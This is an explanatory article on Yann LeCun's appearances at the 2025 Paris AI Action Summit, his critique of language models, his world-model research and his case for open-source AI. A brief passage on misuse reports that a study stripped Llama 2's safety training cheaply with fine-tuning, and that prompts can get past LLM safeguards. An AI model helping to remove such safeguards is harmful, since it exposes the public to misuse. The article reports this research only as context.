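# Yann LeCun's appearances at the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

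## Yann LeCun and the Paris summit week

Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, spoke several times in and around Paris during the week of the AI Action Summit, 6 to 11 February 2025. At the summit, political leaders, companies and researchers discussed how countries should develop and govern artificial intelligence. LeCun argued that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence and that AI platforms should be open source, and he warned governments against regulating research. A large language model, or LLM, learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT and its main competitors run on LLMs, which include the Llama models Meta was releasing at the time.

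### LeCun in February 2025

LeCun became known for his work on convolutional neural networks. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights. A convolutional one applies the same small learned filters to every part of an image, so it can recognise an edge or an eye anywhere in the picture. According to a biography that the Collège de France published with one of his lectures, LeCun studied in Paris, did postdoctoral work in Toronto and joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988. Neural networks later went out of fashion. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he recalls trying to revive interest in them with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio about fifteen years earlier. They succeeded, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

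LeCun was also the founding director of FAIR, Meta's laboratory for fundamental AI research. Meta dates the launch to late 2013, when Mark Zuckerberg went to NeurIPS, the field's main annual conference, to recruit researchers in person. By 2025 LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, and the organisers of the scientific conference in Paris listed both affiliations. He spoke there as an academic, but he was also an executive of a company that gave its models away and had a commercial stake in whether governments would let it continue.

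Throughout the week, LeCun spoke of "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI. He rejects the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals or exceeds people at most mental tasks. He announced his departure from Meta in November 2025, and a month later *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) reported on his plans for a start-up. He kept the name for that company, AMI Labs, where he is now executive chairman.

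### The summit and its programme

The Paris summit was the third in a series. The United Kingdom hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with representatives of 29 governments. It focused on the gravest dangers of AI, including existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Seoul hosted the second in May 2024. France, with India as co-chair, replaced Bletchley's "safety" with "action" in the title and invited far more people. Over a thousand participants came from more than 100 countries.

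The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and the global governance of AI. The dangers that had filled the agenda at Bletchley now came under trust in AI. More than 800 people had been preparing the themes in contact groups since the summer of 2024, and a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions advised the hosts.

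- **6 and 7 February:** the science days, a conference called "AI, Science and Society", at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris).
- **8 and 9 February:** a cultural weekend in Paris, open to the public.
- **10 February:** a forum at the Grand Palais, the exhibition hall in central Paris, for governments, businesses, civil society, researchers, artists and journalists.
- **11 February:** the session of heads of state and government, also at the Grand Palais. More than 100 side events surrounded it, among them a Business Day at STATION F, a start-up campus in Paris.

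LeCun's best-documented appearances were on the first of these dates, at the summit's science days in Palaiseau, well outside Paris, on the campus of the engineering school École Polytechnique. Thierry Coulhon, the president of IP Paris, said in News Tank's *IA : « Conséquences incroyables sur l’économie, la société, l’humanité »* (2025), an interview from the second morning, that the Élysée and the summit's secretariat had suggested the event when IP Paris was already looking for an occasion to launch a new AI research programme. Michael Jordan, a statistician and machine-learning researcher at Berkeley and the French institute Inria, chaired the conference with Eric Moulines of École Polytechnique.

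Coulhon wanted to keep the two meetings separate. He said that economists and political scientists could speak at Palaiseau because they would be speaking as scientists, and that the conference would not intrude on the summit's geopolitical discussions. This separation was hard to maintain because three French ministers attended, and Coulhon himself told the researchers that they had a responsibility to equip world leaders with their insights and questions. IP Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025), which counts 94 speakers and more than 3,800 participants, describes passionate debates about regulation and a majority of scientists in favour of open-source AI. LeCun's advice to governments was therefore less out of place at a scientific conference than Coulhon's description would suggest.

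LeCun's fellow laureate Bengio was on the programme at Palaiseau for the Friday afternoon. Hinton, the third laureate, was due at a separate conference in Paris, held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was then about a year old.

### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, seventeen days before the conference opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an LLM that works through a problem at length before it answers. In *Open Source AI*, a commentary for Linux Foundation Europe, Columbro (2025) explained why this was a surprise: DeepSeek's models matched or exceeded OpenAI's best on reasoning tasks, and the company had reportedly spent $5.6 million on training, against a reported $78 million for GPT-4o.

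R1 was also an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer can release these and still keep the training data and code private. LeCun usually calls all freely available models "open source", though stricter definitions also require an unrestricted licence, the code and information about the training data.

Investors feared that if a good model cost so little to train, the industry might need far fewer of Nvidia's expensive chips, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day. That was the largest one-day loss for any American company, according to *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, a report from the science days by the business school HEC Paris, which puts the total fall on American exchanges at nearly $1 trillion. That same month, OpenAI and partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion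 on AI infrastructure over four years. Delegates therefore came to Paris having recently heard first that the United States would win by outspending everyone, and then that spending might not decide who won.

The French hosts had reason to like the second message. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, said that recent events showed a field "still very open in terms of global competition". Macron invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Before LeCun reached Palaiseau, he had already called the market's reaction "woefully unjustified" and credited DeepSeek's success to open research, according to Capacity's *Meta’s AI chief*. R1 gave him a new example for a case he had been making for years, but it also made governments more worried about models that a rival could download.

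### Where he spoke, and how well the records hold up

LeCun had at least five engagements that week, and perhaps a sixth. The list may well be missing a panel or an interview in French, because there were so many side events on the last day alone.

| Date | Place | Format | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February, session from 5 pm | Science days, Palaiseau | Plenary talk, about 45 minutes | Programme, video of the day, partial transcript, written reports |
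| 6 February, 6:10 pm | Science days, Palaiseau | Discussion with Jordan, Schölkopf and Mallat | Programme, video of the day |
| 6 February or shortly before | Not stated | Remarks to the news agency AFP | Wire story with short quotations |
| 6 or 7 February | Science days | Filmed interview with doctoral students | Video, announced in November 2025 |
| About 7 February | FAIR anniversary event, Paris | Talk to invited guests | Press report in translation |
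| 10 February, doubtful | Not established | Presentation | Press report |

The plenary talk is the best documented of LeCun's appearances. IP Paris' *AI, Science and Society*, the official programme, scheduled Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, and then LeCun for a combined seventy minutes from 5 pm. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, a post on a linguistics blog at the University of Pennsylvania, says LeCun's presentation alone took 45 minutes, some of it lost to trouble with the slide projector, so either Schölkopf spoke briefly or the session overran. The post includes a verbatim transcript of part of the talk, including hesitations. IP Paris also posted video of both days on YouTube, so anyone can check a disputed phrase.

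The HEC Paris report, the fullest written account of LeCun's contribution, agrees closely with the transcript. Both quote him as saying that human intelligence is "quite specialized", and both include his pun on AMI and the French word for friend. HEC Paris tidied his sentences a little. In his list of what future systems need, HEC Paris has "persistent memory" where the blog has "consistent memory", and "persistent" makes better sense. HEC Paris is a partner of IP Paris in the research centre behind the conference, so its report is not independent, but judging by this comparison its quotations are accurate in substance. The report is less clear about when he said what. It places his advice to young researchers in his address to the amphitheatre, but it prints several other remarks without naming a session, and some of those may come from the discussion later that evening.

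In that discussion, which the programme calls a fireside chat, LeCun appeared with Schölkopf, Jordan and Stéphane Mallat, a mathematician at the Collège de France. Like LeCun, Jordan and Schölkopf were critical of the claims being made about LLMs at the time. The published accounts of the conference do not cover the session separately, so the video is the only good way to distinguish what was said there from what was said in the talk.

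In brief remarks to AFP, carried by International Business Times, LeCun predicts that people will soon deal with the digital world through AI assistants, calls for open-source development, and asks governments not to regulate research. AFP did not say where or on what day it spoke to him, but it was no later than Thursday 6 February, because the story appeared in the 7 February edition of Dawn (2025), a Pakistani newspaper, and refers to Thursday's events in the past tense. AFP cut words from the middle of his sentence on regulation. The meaning survives, but the missing words may have included a qualification.

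Doctoral students at IP Paris also interviewed LeCun on camera during the science days in February. They discussed how to measure intelligence in AI models, the problems he saw in current research, and the responsibilities that come with recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see on social media. The institute announced the film on 28 November 2025 in *Global AI Insights* (2025), as part of a series with the conference's speakers, and introduced him as Meta's former chief AI scientist. LeCun gave the interview before he left Meta, though its late release could suggest otherwise.

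LeCun also spoke to invited guests at a celebration of FAIR's ten years in Paris, probably around 7 February. *Meta's head of AI*, a report by the German technology site heise online, describes the event but gives no date. The ten years must be those of the Paris laboratory, which opened in 2015, because FAIR as a whole had passed that mark in 2023. A second heise online report from the event, *Meta FAIR*, covers research on reading language from brain activity that Meta presented to the guests. Meta published that research on 7 February and announced it the same day in *Using AI to decode language from the brain* (2025), which opens by looking back over the Paris laboratory's decade. That date, a Friday, would also fit LeCun's schedule, since the programme at Palaiseau had him on stage only on the Thursday. The celebration could still have taken place a few days before or after the research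 was published.

The heise account also needs to be read with more care for wording than the others. Its English text is a machine-assisted translation from German and contains plain mistakes. It expands AMI as "Advancements in human-robotic intelligence" and says Meta does not release Llama's weights, which are the part Meta lets people download. The report is therefore poor evidence of LeCun's exact words, though it is good evidence of the positions he took in front of Meta's guests. Meta paid the reporter's travel costs, which heise online disclosed, adding that the company had set no conditions on the coverage.

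The last entry may not be a separate event. Business Insider reported a presentation by LeCun that it dated to Monday 10 February, the day of the forum at the Grand Palais. Its quotes from him about companies on the West Coast of the United States and about keeping science secret closely match what HEC Paris reports him saying in Palaiseau four days earlier.

One explanation is that LeCun gave a single talk and Business Insider got the day wrong. IP Paris billed its conference as the science days "of the AI Action Summit", so a journalist could truthfully write that LeCun had spoken "at the summit" if he had spoken only in Palaiseau on Thursday evening. The heise report also quotes him on open source "at the AI Summit in Paris" without giving a day or a room.

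But LeCun also repeats himself. Language Log called the talk he gave at the Flatiron Institute in New York that April "essentially identical" to the one in Palaiseau, so he could easily have reused a few lines four days after Palaiseau. The foreign ministry's timetable lists a forum on the Monday where he could have done so, but it names no speakers. A single talk is the simpler explanation, though the evidence does not settle the question. The remarks that appear in both reports are most safely dated to 6 February, because they can be checked against a recording from that day.

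## The 6 February keynote on the limits of language models

At Palaiseau, LeCun argued in several steps that systems that predict text will not reach human-level intelligence, because their errors accumulate and because text leaves out most of what people know about the world. He said researchers should build systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. Written accounts of the talk include his main points but little of the arithmetic, which appears in the slides for two other versions of the lecture: *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), from Harvard ten months earlier, and *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), from New York University seven months later. The main steps are in the same order in both decks, and the quotations from Palaiseau match them closely, so he probably followed that order there too.

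### "Exponential divergence"

LeCun told the audience that "auto-regressive LLMs are doomed," according to Alfonso Mateos Vicente, a master's student at École Polytechnique. The Chinese technology blog 科技世代千高原 reposted his account of the conference as *人工智能行动峰会巴黎理工分会场*. An autoregressive model predicts one token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text so far, and uses that text to predict the next. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

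HEC Paris reports that LeCun warned of "exponential divergence", and both slide decks give the formula behind the phrase. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e, the probability of an error at each token, is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct with probability 0.37, and one of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.00004. Reducing e to 0.001 raises the probability for the 1,000-token answer to 0.37, but it still falls as answers get longer. In his slides, LeCun describes the problem as unfixable without a major redesign.

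The algebra is right, but it needs two assumptions. One is that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. LeCun's Harvard slide gave the formula without that condition; by September 2025 he had added "assuming independence of errors". In real text, most tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are nearly certain, and the risk of error is concentrated in the few where the model has a real choice. If only five tokens in a 100-token answer each carry the one per cent risk, the answer has a 0.95 probability of being correct.

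The other assumption is that a model can never recover from a mistake. Suppose instead that it goes wrong with probability e at each token and, once wrong, gets back on course with probability r at each token. As the answer gets longer, the probability that the model is on course at the end levels off at r/(e + r), which is about 0.91 if e is 0.01 and r is 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative, and a model that rarely corrects its mistakes would do much worse. How often models recover has to be measured by experiment, but reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 do sometimes go back and correct their mistakes.

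Lokad, a supply-chain software company, objected instead on its blog in 2024 that the argument would hold only if the goal were a single correct answer. That objection doesn't apply to the version on the slides, which allows for a set of correct answers. Still, e gets smaller as the set gets larger, and most questions have a great many acceptable ways to write the answer.

LeCun also objects to how little computation goes into each answer. *Steering the future of AI* (2025), Digital Watch's summary of a conversation he had that July, reports him as saying that LLMs use a fixed amount of computation for every response. His Harvard slides more precisely describe a constant number of steps between input and output. That is true of each token, but a model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before it answers does at least a hundred times as much computation as one that writes 100.

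### The four-year-old's data

LeCun then turned from how LLMs write to what they learn from. "A four-year-old child has seen more data than the largest LLMs," he said at Palaiseau, counting what reaches the brain through the eyes. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, in the first four years. Two million optic nerve fibres each carry about one byte a second, for a total of about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes over that time.

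For the other side of the comparison, LeCun's New York slides put an LLM's training text at 3 × 10^13 tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that he used the round figure of 10^14 bytes for public text at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026. The margin between the two sides of the comparison had once been far wider.

| Occasion | Bytes per fibre per second | Child | Text | LeCun's conclusion |
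|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, March 2024 | 10 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 0.2 × 10^14 | "50 times more" |
| New York, September 2025 | 1 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 0.9 × 10^14 | "more" |
| RAISE, July 2026 | not given | about 10^14 | about 10^14 | "as much" |

By the time of the Palaiseau keynote, LeCun had cut his estimate for each fibre to a tenth of its earlier value. An estimate that can change tenfold cannot support a claim about a difference of 20 to 30 per cent, so his 2026 wording, "as much", fits the figures better than "more".

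Raw bytes are also a doubtful measure of what a learner gets. An hour spent staring at a bedroom ceiling adds 7.2 billion bytes to the child's total but almost no new information, whereas writers have already removed most of the repetition from text. Children born blind receive none of the bytes in the calculation and still develop human intelligence, though touch and hearing give them plenty of contact with the physical world. The comparison still supports a more modest point, that a system trained on text alone misses a source of experience about as large as all public text. Many leading models are now trained on images as well, so fewer of them fit that description than when LeCun first made the comparison.

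### AMI and the missing abilities

LeCun objected to the term AGI just before he listed what machines lack. He argued that human intelligence is itself specialised. LeCun and Manyika develop this argument, pointing out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess and that the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning imply that any learning system can learn only a small share of possible tasks efficiently.

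LeCun says in his Harvard slides that there is no question machines will eventually surpass people in all domains, and he told Manyika much the same. His doubt is about how they will get there. HEC Paris describes him as somewhat sceptical that AI will reach the human level, but this is a difference in wording.

In the passage that Language Log transcribed, LeCun lists five features he wants in AI systems. They would learn world models from the senses, which are internal models that predict how the world will change after an action. They would also have lasting memory, plan actions towards an objective, and reason. Finally, they would be controllable and safe "by design", whereas LLMs depend on fine-tuning, which is further training to change a finished model's behaviour.

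### Choosing actions under constraints

World models, planning and safety come together in what LeCun calls objective-driven AI. The system first turns what it perceives into a representation of the present state, s₀. It then imagines a sequence of actions, and its world model predicts the state after each one. Finally it searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost:

minimise C(s_T) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_T), where each s_(t+1) is the world model's prediction from s_t and the action a_t

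C is the task cost, which measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal. G is the guardrail cost, which the designers fix in advance and the system cannot change. For a robot arm putting a cup on a shelf, C could be the distance between the cup and the shelf, and G could add a very large penalty to any predicted state in which the arm hits someone. Engineers have long controlled machines this way, using a method called model predictive control, to which LeCun adds a world model learned from data.

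Fine-tuning constrains a model during training. It makes bad outputs less likely, but an unusual prompt may still produce one. LeCun's design applies guardrails each time the system chooses an action. These guardrails can stop only the harms that the world model predicts, and someone has to write a function that recognises harm in a representation the machine learned by itself. If a guardrail is one objective among several, a strong enough task objective can also outweigh it, unless the designers make the guardrail an absolute limit. There is a broader dispute over whether any of this would keep a far more capable system under human control.

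Long tasks need planning at several levels. LeCun's slides illustrate this with a trip from his New York office to Paris. At the top level, the plan is to reach the airport and catch a plane, while a lower-level plan is to go down to the street and hail a taxi. Each level has guardrails. At Palaiseau, he counted hierarchical planning among the major unsolved problems, along with training large world models and planning under uncertainty.

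### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun said, "We need to stop trying to predict what we can't predict." He proposes his joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) as a way to learn a world model without attempting such predictions.

A model can give every possible next word in a text a probability because the vocabulary is finite. No model can do this for every possible image in a video. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has about 10^24,000 possible versions. According to heise online, LeCun used the example of a room at the FAIR anniversary in Paris, saying that you cannot work out from one half of it what the other half looks like.

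In a JEPA, one encoder turns the present input x into a representation, and another encodes the future or hidden input y. A predictor then predicts the second representation from the first. Because the training error is measured between representations, the encoders can drop unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves, and keep what helps prediction. LeCun often compares this with the gas laws, which predict pressure from temperature without tracking the position of every molecule.

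If the encoders turn every input into the same constant, the system predicts perfectly but learns nothing, a failure researchers call collapse. LeCun prefers to prevent this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards representations for carrying as much information as possible. Another remedy trains one encoder to match a slowly updated copy of itself, though LeCun acknowledges in his slides that nobody completely understands why it works.

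LeCun's evidence for the approach includes I-JEPA, a version for still images, which trained quickly and beat methods that reconstruct missing pixels at image recognition. His broader claim that generative models do not work for images and video is harder to defend. A video generator only has to produce a plausible frame, not list the probability of every possible one. LeCun replies that plausible invented detail does not help in understanding the world. Yet his New York slides present a navigation model he helped create that generates video from a sequence of movements and uses the video for planning.

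### What he told researchers to do

Near the end of the talk, LeCun told the researchers and students in the room, "If you are interested in human-level AI, don't work on LLMs!" He also advised them to abandon generative models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns through trial and error, guided by rewards.

In the Harvard version of the advice, LeCun recommends four changes. He would replace generative models with joint-embedding models, and probabilistic models with energy-based models, which give inputs that belong together a lower score than inputs that do not. He would replace "contrastive" training, which needs made-up examples of bad pairs, with methods that limit how many pairs can score low. He would also replace reinforcement learning with model predictive control, but keep reinforcement learning for correcting the world model, or the part that estimates future costs,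 when a plan turns out badly. "Abandon", the word HEC Paris quotes, is therefore a little stronger than the advice he had set out in detail.

LeCun's advice was brave in February 2025 because OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had just shown how much reinforcement learning could improve an LLM's reasoning, and many laboratories were copying the method.

### The evening discussion

Nobody in the panel discussion after the keynote was there to defend LLMs. In his own talk just before LeCun's, Schölkopf had called them "cultural learners" that lack understanding, and compared them to a Scrabble champion who memorised the French vocabulary without speaking French. Mateos Vicente also attributes the Scrabble comparison to LeCun, which may be a mistake in his notes. His is the only detailed written account of the discussion, so its quotations are good evidence of each speaker's position but weaker evidence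 of their exact words. He also names a fifth panellist, Asuman Özdağlar of MIT, whom IP Paris' programme does not list for the session.

The panel argued mostly about the effects of AI. Meta was selling smart glasses, but Jordan said he wanted an assistant that did things for him, not glasses that reminded him of a meeting. LeCun thought people exaggerated AI's energy use, since hundreds of engineers were working on efficiency and had a strong commercial incentive to succeed. Schölkopf disagreed, saying that even simple queries use a lot of computing power. He also worried that people would grow lazy and read summaries instead of originals.

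Mallat worried that huge companies control the models and can run them in their own interest. Without rules, he said, a few monopolies might decide everyone's future. Jordan wanted regulation to wait until the technology had matured, but Mallat replied that everything ends up regulated sooner or later. Schölkopf said that technical experts write the best rules. Özdağlar said that rules should make AI systems easier to understand, because a doctor cannot use a prediction without knowing the reasons for it. LeCun, an executive at Facebook's owner, Meta, dismissed the fear of a flood of AI-generated information, saying "we choose what we read", although Facebook's algorithms choose much of what its users see.

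Jordan's best-known line from the conference, that no new technology had ever raised so much "hype and hysteria", appears to come from his own keynote. HEC Paris quotes it among his remarks from that speech, which the programme lists for the next afternoon.

### V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs

In June 2025, four months after the keynote, LeCun and his colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained in two stages. They first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the representations of hidden parts of the video. They then trained a predictor that also takes actions into account, using less than 62 hours of robot video.

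The resulting model could control robot arms in two laboratories where it had collected no data. Given a picture of the goal, it planned how to pick up an object and move it, without training for that task or any reward. In tests on video alone, it recognised 77.3 per cent of actions in a standard set of clips that depend on motion. It also scored 39.7 at predicting a person's next action, on a measure that allows five guesses, beating earlier systems built for that purpose.

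The V-JEPA 2 results support the idea of learning by observation and planning with a learned model, but the system is still far less capable than a cat. The robot tasks were short, the goals were given as pictures, and the experiment did not test guardrails. To answer questions about video, the researchers had to connect V-JEPA 2 to an LLM.

By then LeCun was losing the argument inside Meta. He later said that Mark Zuckerberg had backed his world-model project, but during 2025 the company redirected its AI organisation to catch up on LLMs. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, a report on his 2026 appearance at the VivaTech fair, adds that the change pulled FAIR into short-term work and that there was talk of restricting publications. LeCun also cited a commercial mismatch, since the customers he had in mind were factories, power plants and drug manufacturers, and Meta does not sell to industry.

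LeCun co-founded AMI Labs in Paris in December 2025. The following March, the company raised $1.03 billion in its seed round, a record at the time for a European start-up. The money pays for a serious test of his ideas but is not evidence that they work, and the company does not expect a product for around five years.

### LLMs since the talk

The evidence hardest to reconcile with LeCun's view comes from mathematics. His Harvard slides listed "reasoning, planning, math" among the things LLMs are not good for. In July 2025, five months after the talk, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary English, whereas Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which had solved three of the six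 problems a year earlier, used Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

The divergence formula implies that long proofs are especially likely to fail. For a 2,000-token proof to have an equal chance of being right or wrong, the error rate per token, e, would have to be about 0.00035. Systems that produce correct proofs of this length either make errors that rarely or, more plausibly, find and repair them.

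LeCun answered this in his conversation with Manyika. A program or a proof can be run and checked, so a system can generate many candidates and keep the good ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.37, ten independent attempts include at least one success 99 per cent of the time. He calls this a very primitive form of search, and says that systems which do it are "no longer pure LLMs". This is a fair point, but it narrows his original claim. If adding a checker and a search is enough to avoid the failure the formula predicts, then the formula is an argument only against using LLMs on their own, not against building on them.

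LeCun's own view of what LLMs can do has shifted. In 2026 he called them superhuman at translation and some coding, and the newsletter Vanagon reports him saying that they excel at text, code and maths. He still describes them as recombining stored knowledge, though the Olympiad sets new problems every year.

He has a better case on perception. At RAISE he called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" with real signals such as video, and said this was why there were still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere. "Useless" goes too far, because an LLM connected to V-JEPA 2, a model from his own project, scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos. That was among the best results for a system of its size. But the LLM relied on a separate model to interpret the video, which fits his argument well. He also sees a weakness with text. He told Manyika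 that developers fine-tune a model on common questions, but it can still fail on a slightly different version of one it has handled before.

None of this has changed his conclusion. In April 2026 he told an audience in Rhode Island that the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that agents built on LLMs mostly cannot predict the results of their own actions, which might make them dangerous. He was also cautious about his own programme, saying that at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path.

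## The case for open-source AI

The last slide of LeCun's New York lecture moves from how to build AI to who should control it, and its wording closely matches his remarks at Palaiseau. He had raised the issue before. According to ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?*, he had signed an open letter telling President Biden that AI should not be "under the control of a select few corporate entities". In March 2024, he called the concentration of power in proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

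### What he argued in Paris

LeCun's argument starts from a forecast that "all our interactions with the digital world" might soon take place through intelligent assistants. He gave the forecast to AFP, in a story from 6 or 7 February 2025 that International Business Times carried. If he is right, whoever trains the assistants will influence what most people read, in which languages and with what slant.

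According to HEC Paris, LeCun said at Palaiseau on 6 February that "culture and knowledge cannot be controlled by a few companies," meaning companies on the American West Coast or in China. His reason, given on his New York slide, is that people need a variety of assistants for the same reasons they need a free press.

LeCun also thinks open research moves faster, because each group can build on what the others publish. According to HEC Paris, he said a country that kept its science secret would be making "a huge mistake". He added that open models were overtaking proprietary ones "slowly but surely".

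He therefore argued that governments "should support open source AI", in heise online's translation of his remarks at the summit. He also told AFP that they "must agree not to regulate research and development and exchange of scientific information", because such regulation would be "a disaster" that left AI with a tiny number of companies. HEC Paris reports that he feared rivalry between countries would tempt governments to make releasing open models illegal.

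Open weights only partly solve the problem LeCun describes. Anyone can adapt an open-weight model, but every adapted version inherits the original developer's choice of training data. According to Digital Watch, LeCun predicted in July 2025 that two or three foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, would dominate, and that one or two of them would be open. Variety would then have to come from what people build on top of those models.

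LeCun often compares open-source AI with the internet. In his keynote at the United Nations Open Source Week in June 2026, he recalled that companies in the 1990s ran websites on proprietary machines and software from firms such as Sun Microsystems, then switched to free software on ordinary hardware. However, training a leading language model takes far more computing power than the laptop a volunteer needs to improve the free operating system Linux.

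### Was anyone about to ban open models?

LeCun had some reason to worry about a ban on open models, though neither the US government nor the EU was proposing to outlaw them as such. On 29 January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China, and critics pointed out that it could make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime. But the bill concerned where a model came from, not whether it was open. The Biden administration's export rule of the same month restricted the weights of the most powerful closed models and exempted published weights.

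The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also restricts research less than his warning might suggest. It does not apply to AI built solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model reaches the market. Developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and architecture, are exempt from the Act's technical documentation requirements. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

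This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest version of Llama 3.1, nearly four times the threshold.

LeCun's demand is hardest to apply when a model is released. Publishing a model's weights is a form of scientific exchange, but it also gives a finished product to anyone who wants it. A government can leave all research alone and still regulate publication, as the EU does.

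### Llama's licence and Meta's interest

Llama was not open source in the strict sense. Its licence required companies with 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, as GZERO Media notes. Fortune (2024) reported that Llama did not meet the new definition of open source AI from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard for open-source licences. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a limit based on user numbers also disqualifies a licence from the AI Act's open-source exemption.

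The Open Source Initiative (2025) complained in a letter to the Commission that May that such models are free and open only "until a business wants to compete with them". It also said that Meta prohibits using Llama to train other AI systems, but this was out of date. Meta had allowed it since Llama 3.1, in July 2024, if the new model's name began with "Llama".

From September 2024, Meta's terms also gave companies based in the EU no rights to the Llama models that could read images. This restriction was more awkward for LeCun, because a Paris start-up could not legally build on those models while he was recommending open platforms in the city.

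Openness suited Meta commercially. The company earns its money from advertising, so it loses little in sales by giving a model away, and doing so puts pressure on rivals that charge for theirs. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* explains that outside developers also find ways to make a free model more efficient. Even so, according to French Tech Journal, LeCun recalled in 2026 that Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2. He said that he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued vehemently for the release, and that Zuckerberg eventually agreed.

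### What DeepSeek's success showed

In a post quoted by ITPro, LeCun took DeepSeek's R1 to mean that "open-source models are surpassing proprietary ones". He said DeepSeek had benefited from Llama and from PyTorch, the free software library that Meta developed for building neural networks, according to International Business Times UK's *'The Power of Open Source'*.

LeCun was partly right that DeepSeek built on open-source work. DeepSeek's first language models closely followed Llama's design, and it built some of the smaller versions of R1 directly on Llama. But it built the full R1 on a model it had trained from scratch, and the full R1 roughly equalled OpenAI's o1 rather than surpassing it. Closed models may also have helped Chinese developers. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee found in a report that much of China's apparent progress rests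 on capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

R1 is better evidence that secrecy delays competitors only briefly. OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1 and hid most of the model's reasoning from users, yet DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months after o1's first preview. An American official could take this as a reason to protect secrets better, since Llama had helped a Chinese competitor. When Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic raised this point in July 2025, LeCun said of Llama, "It's not an American model, it's a French model," explaining that 12 of the 13 people who built the first version had worked in Paris.

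### Misuse, and models nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that criminals and hostile states can download them too. The International AI Safety Report, which nearly a hundred experts led by Bengio published in January 2025, accepts that open models help research and innovation but warns that nobody can withdraw a model once copies are circulating. The second edition, from February 2026, adds that users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring them.

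Safeguards are cheap to remove because developers add most of them by fine-tuning, which more fine-tuning can undo. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safeguards from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and a budget of less than $200. A company that keeps its weights private can look for abuse, close an account, and correct a fault for every user at once.

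Licence terms do little to stop someone who ignores them. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese university researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, used Llama 2 to build ChatBIT, a model for military use. Reuters broke the story in November 2024, and GZERO Media later reported it.

LeCun gave his fullest reply at the UN in June 2026. He said LLMs almost never provide information that is not already in a textbook or library, and that having a recipe for a bioweapon is easy but building one is "incredibly complicated". On hacking, he argued that a model that can find weaknesses in software can also help the software's owners fix them, and that defenders outnumber attackers. He compared restricting access to limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

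LeCun's point about bioweapons works well against a model that only recites a recipe, but less well against one that helps a novice through failed experiments, which is the part he says is hard. In hacking, defenders have to fix every vulnerable machine, while an attacker needs only one they missed. The developer of a closed model can also give defenders access first, which isn't possible with an open release because everyone gets the model on the same day.

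LeCun conceded to the UN that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe" because someone can always write a prompt that gets past their safeguards. This helps his case for open-source AI because, if he is right, keeping a model closed offers less protection than its developer might claim, though the developer can still respond to each new attack.

### Who leads in open models now

Meta became a weaker example of openness within a year of the summit. In remarks that the CFA Institute (2026) published in January, LeCun said, "Over the last year, we've lost ground." By June, the best freely available models came from China, and LeCun was promoting open source from outside Meta.

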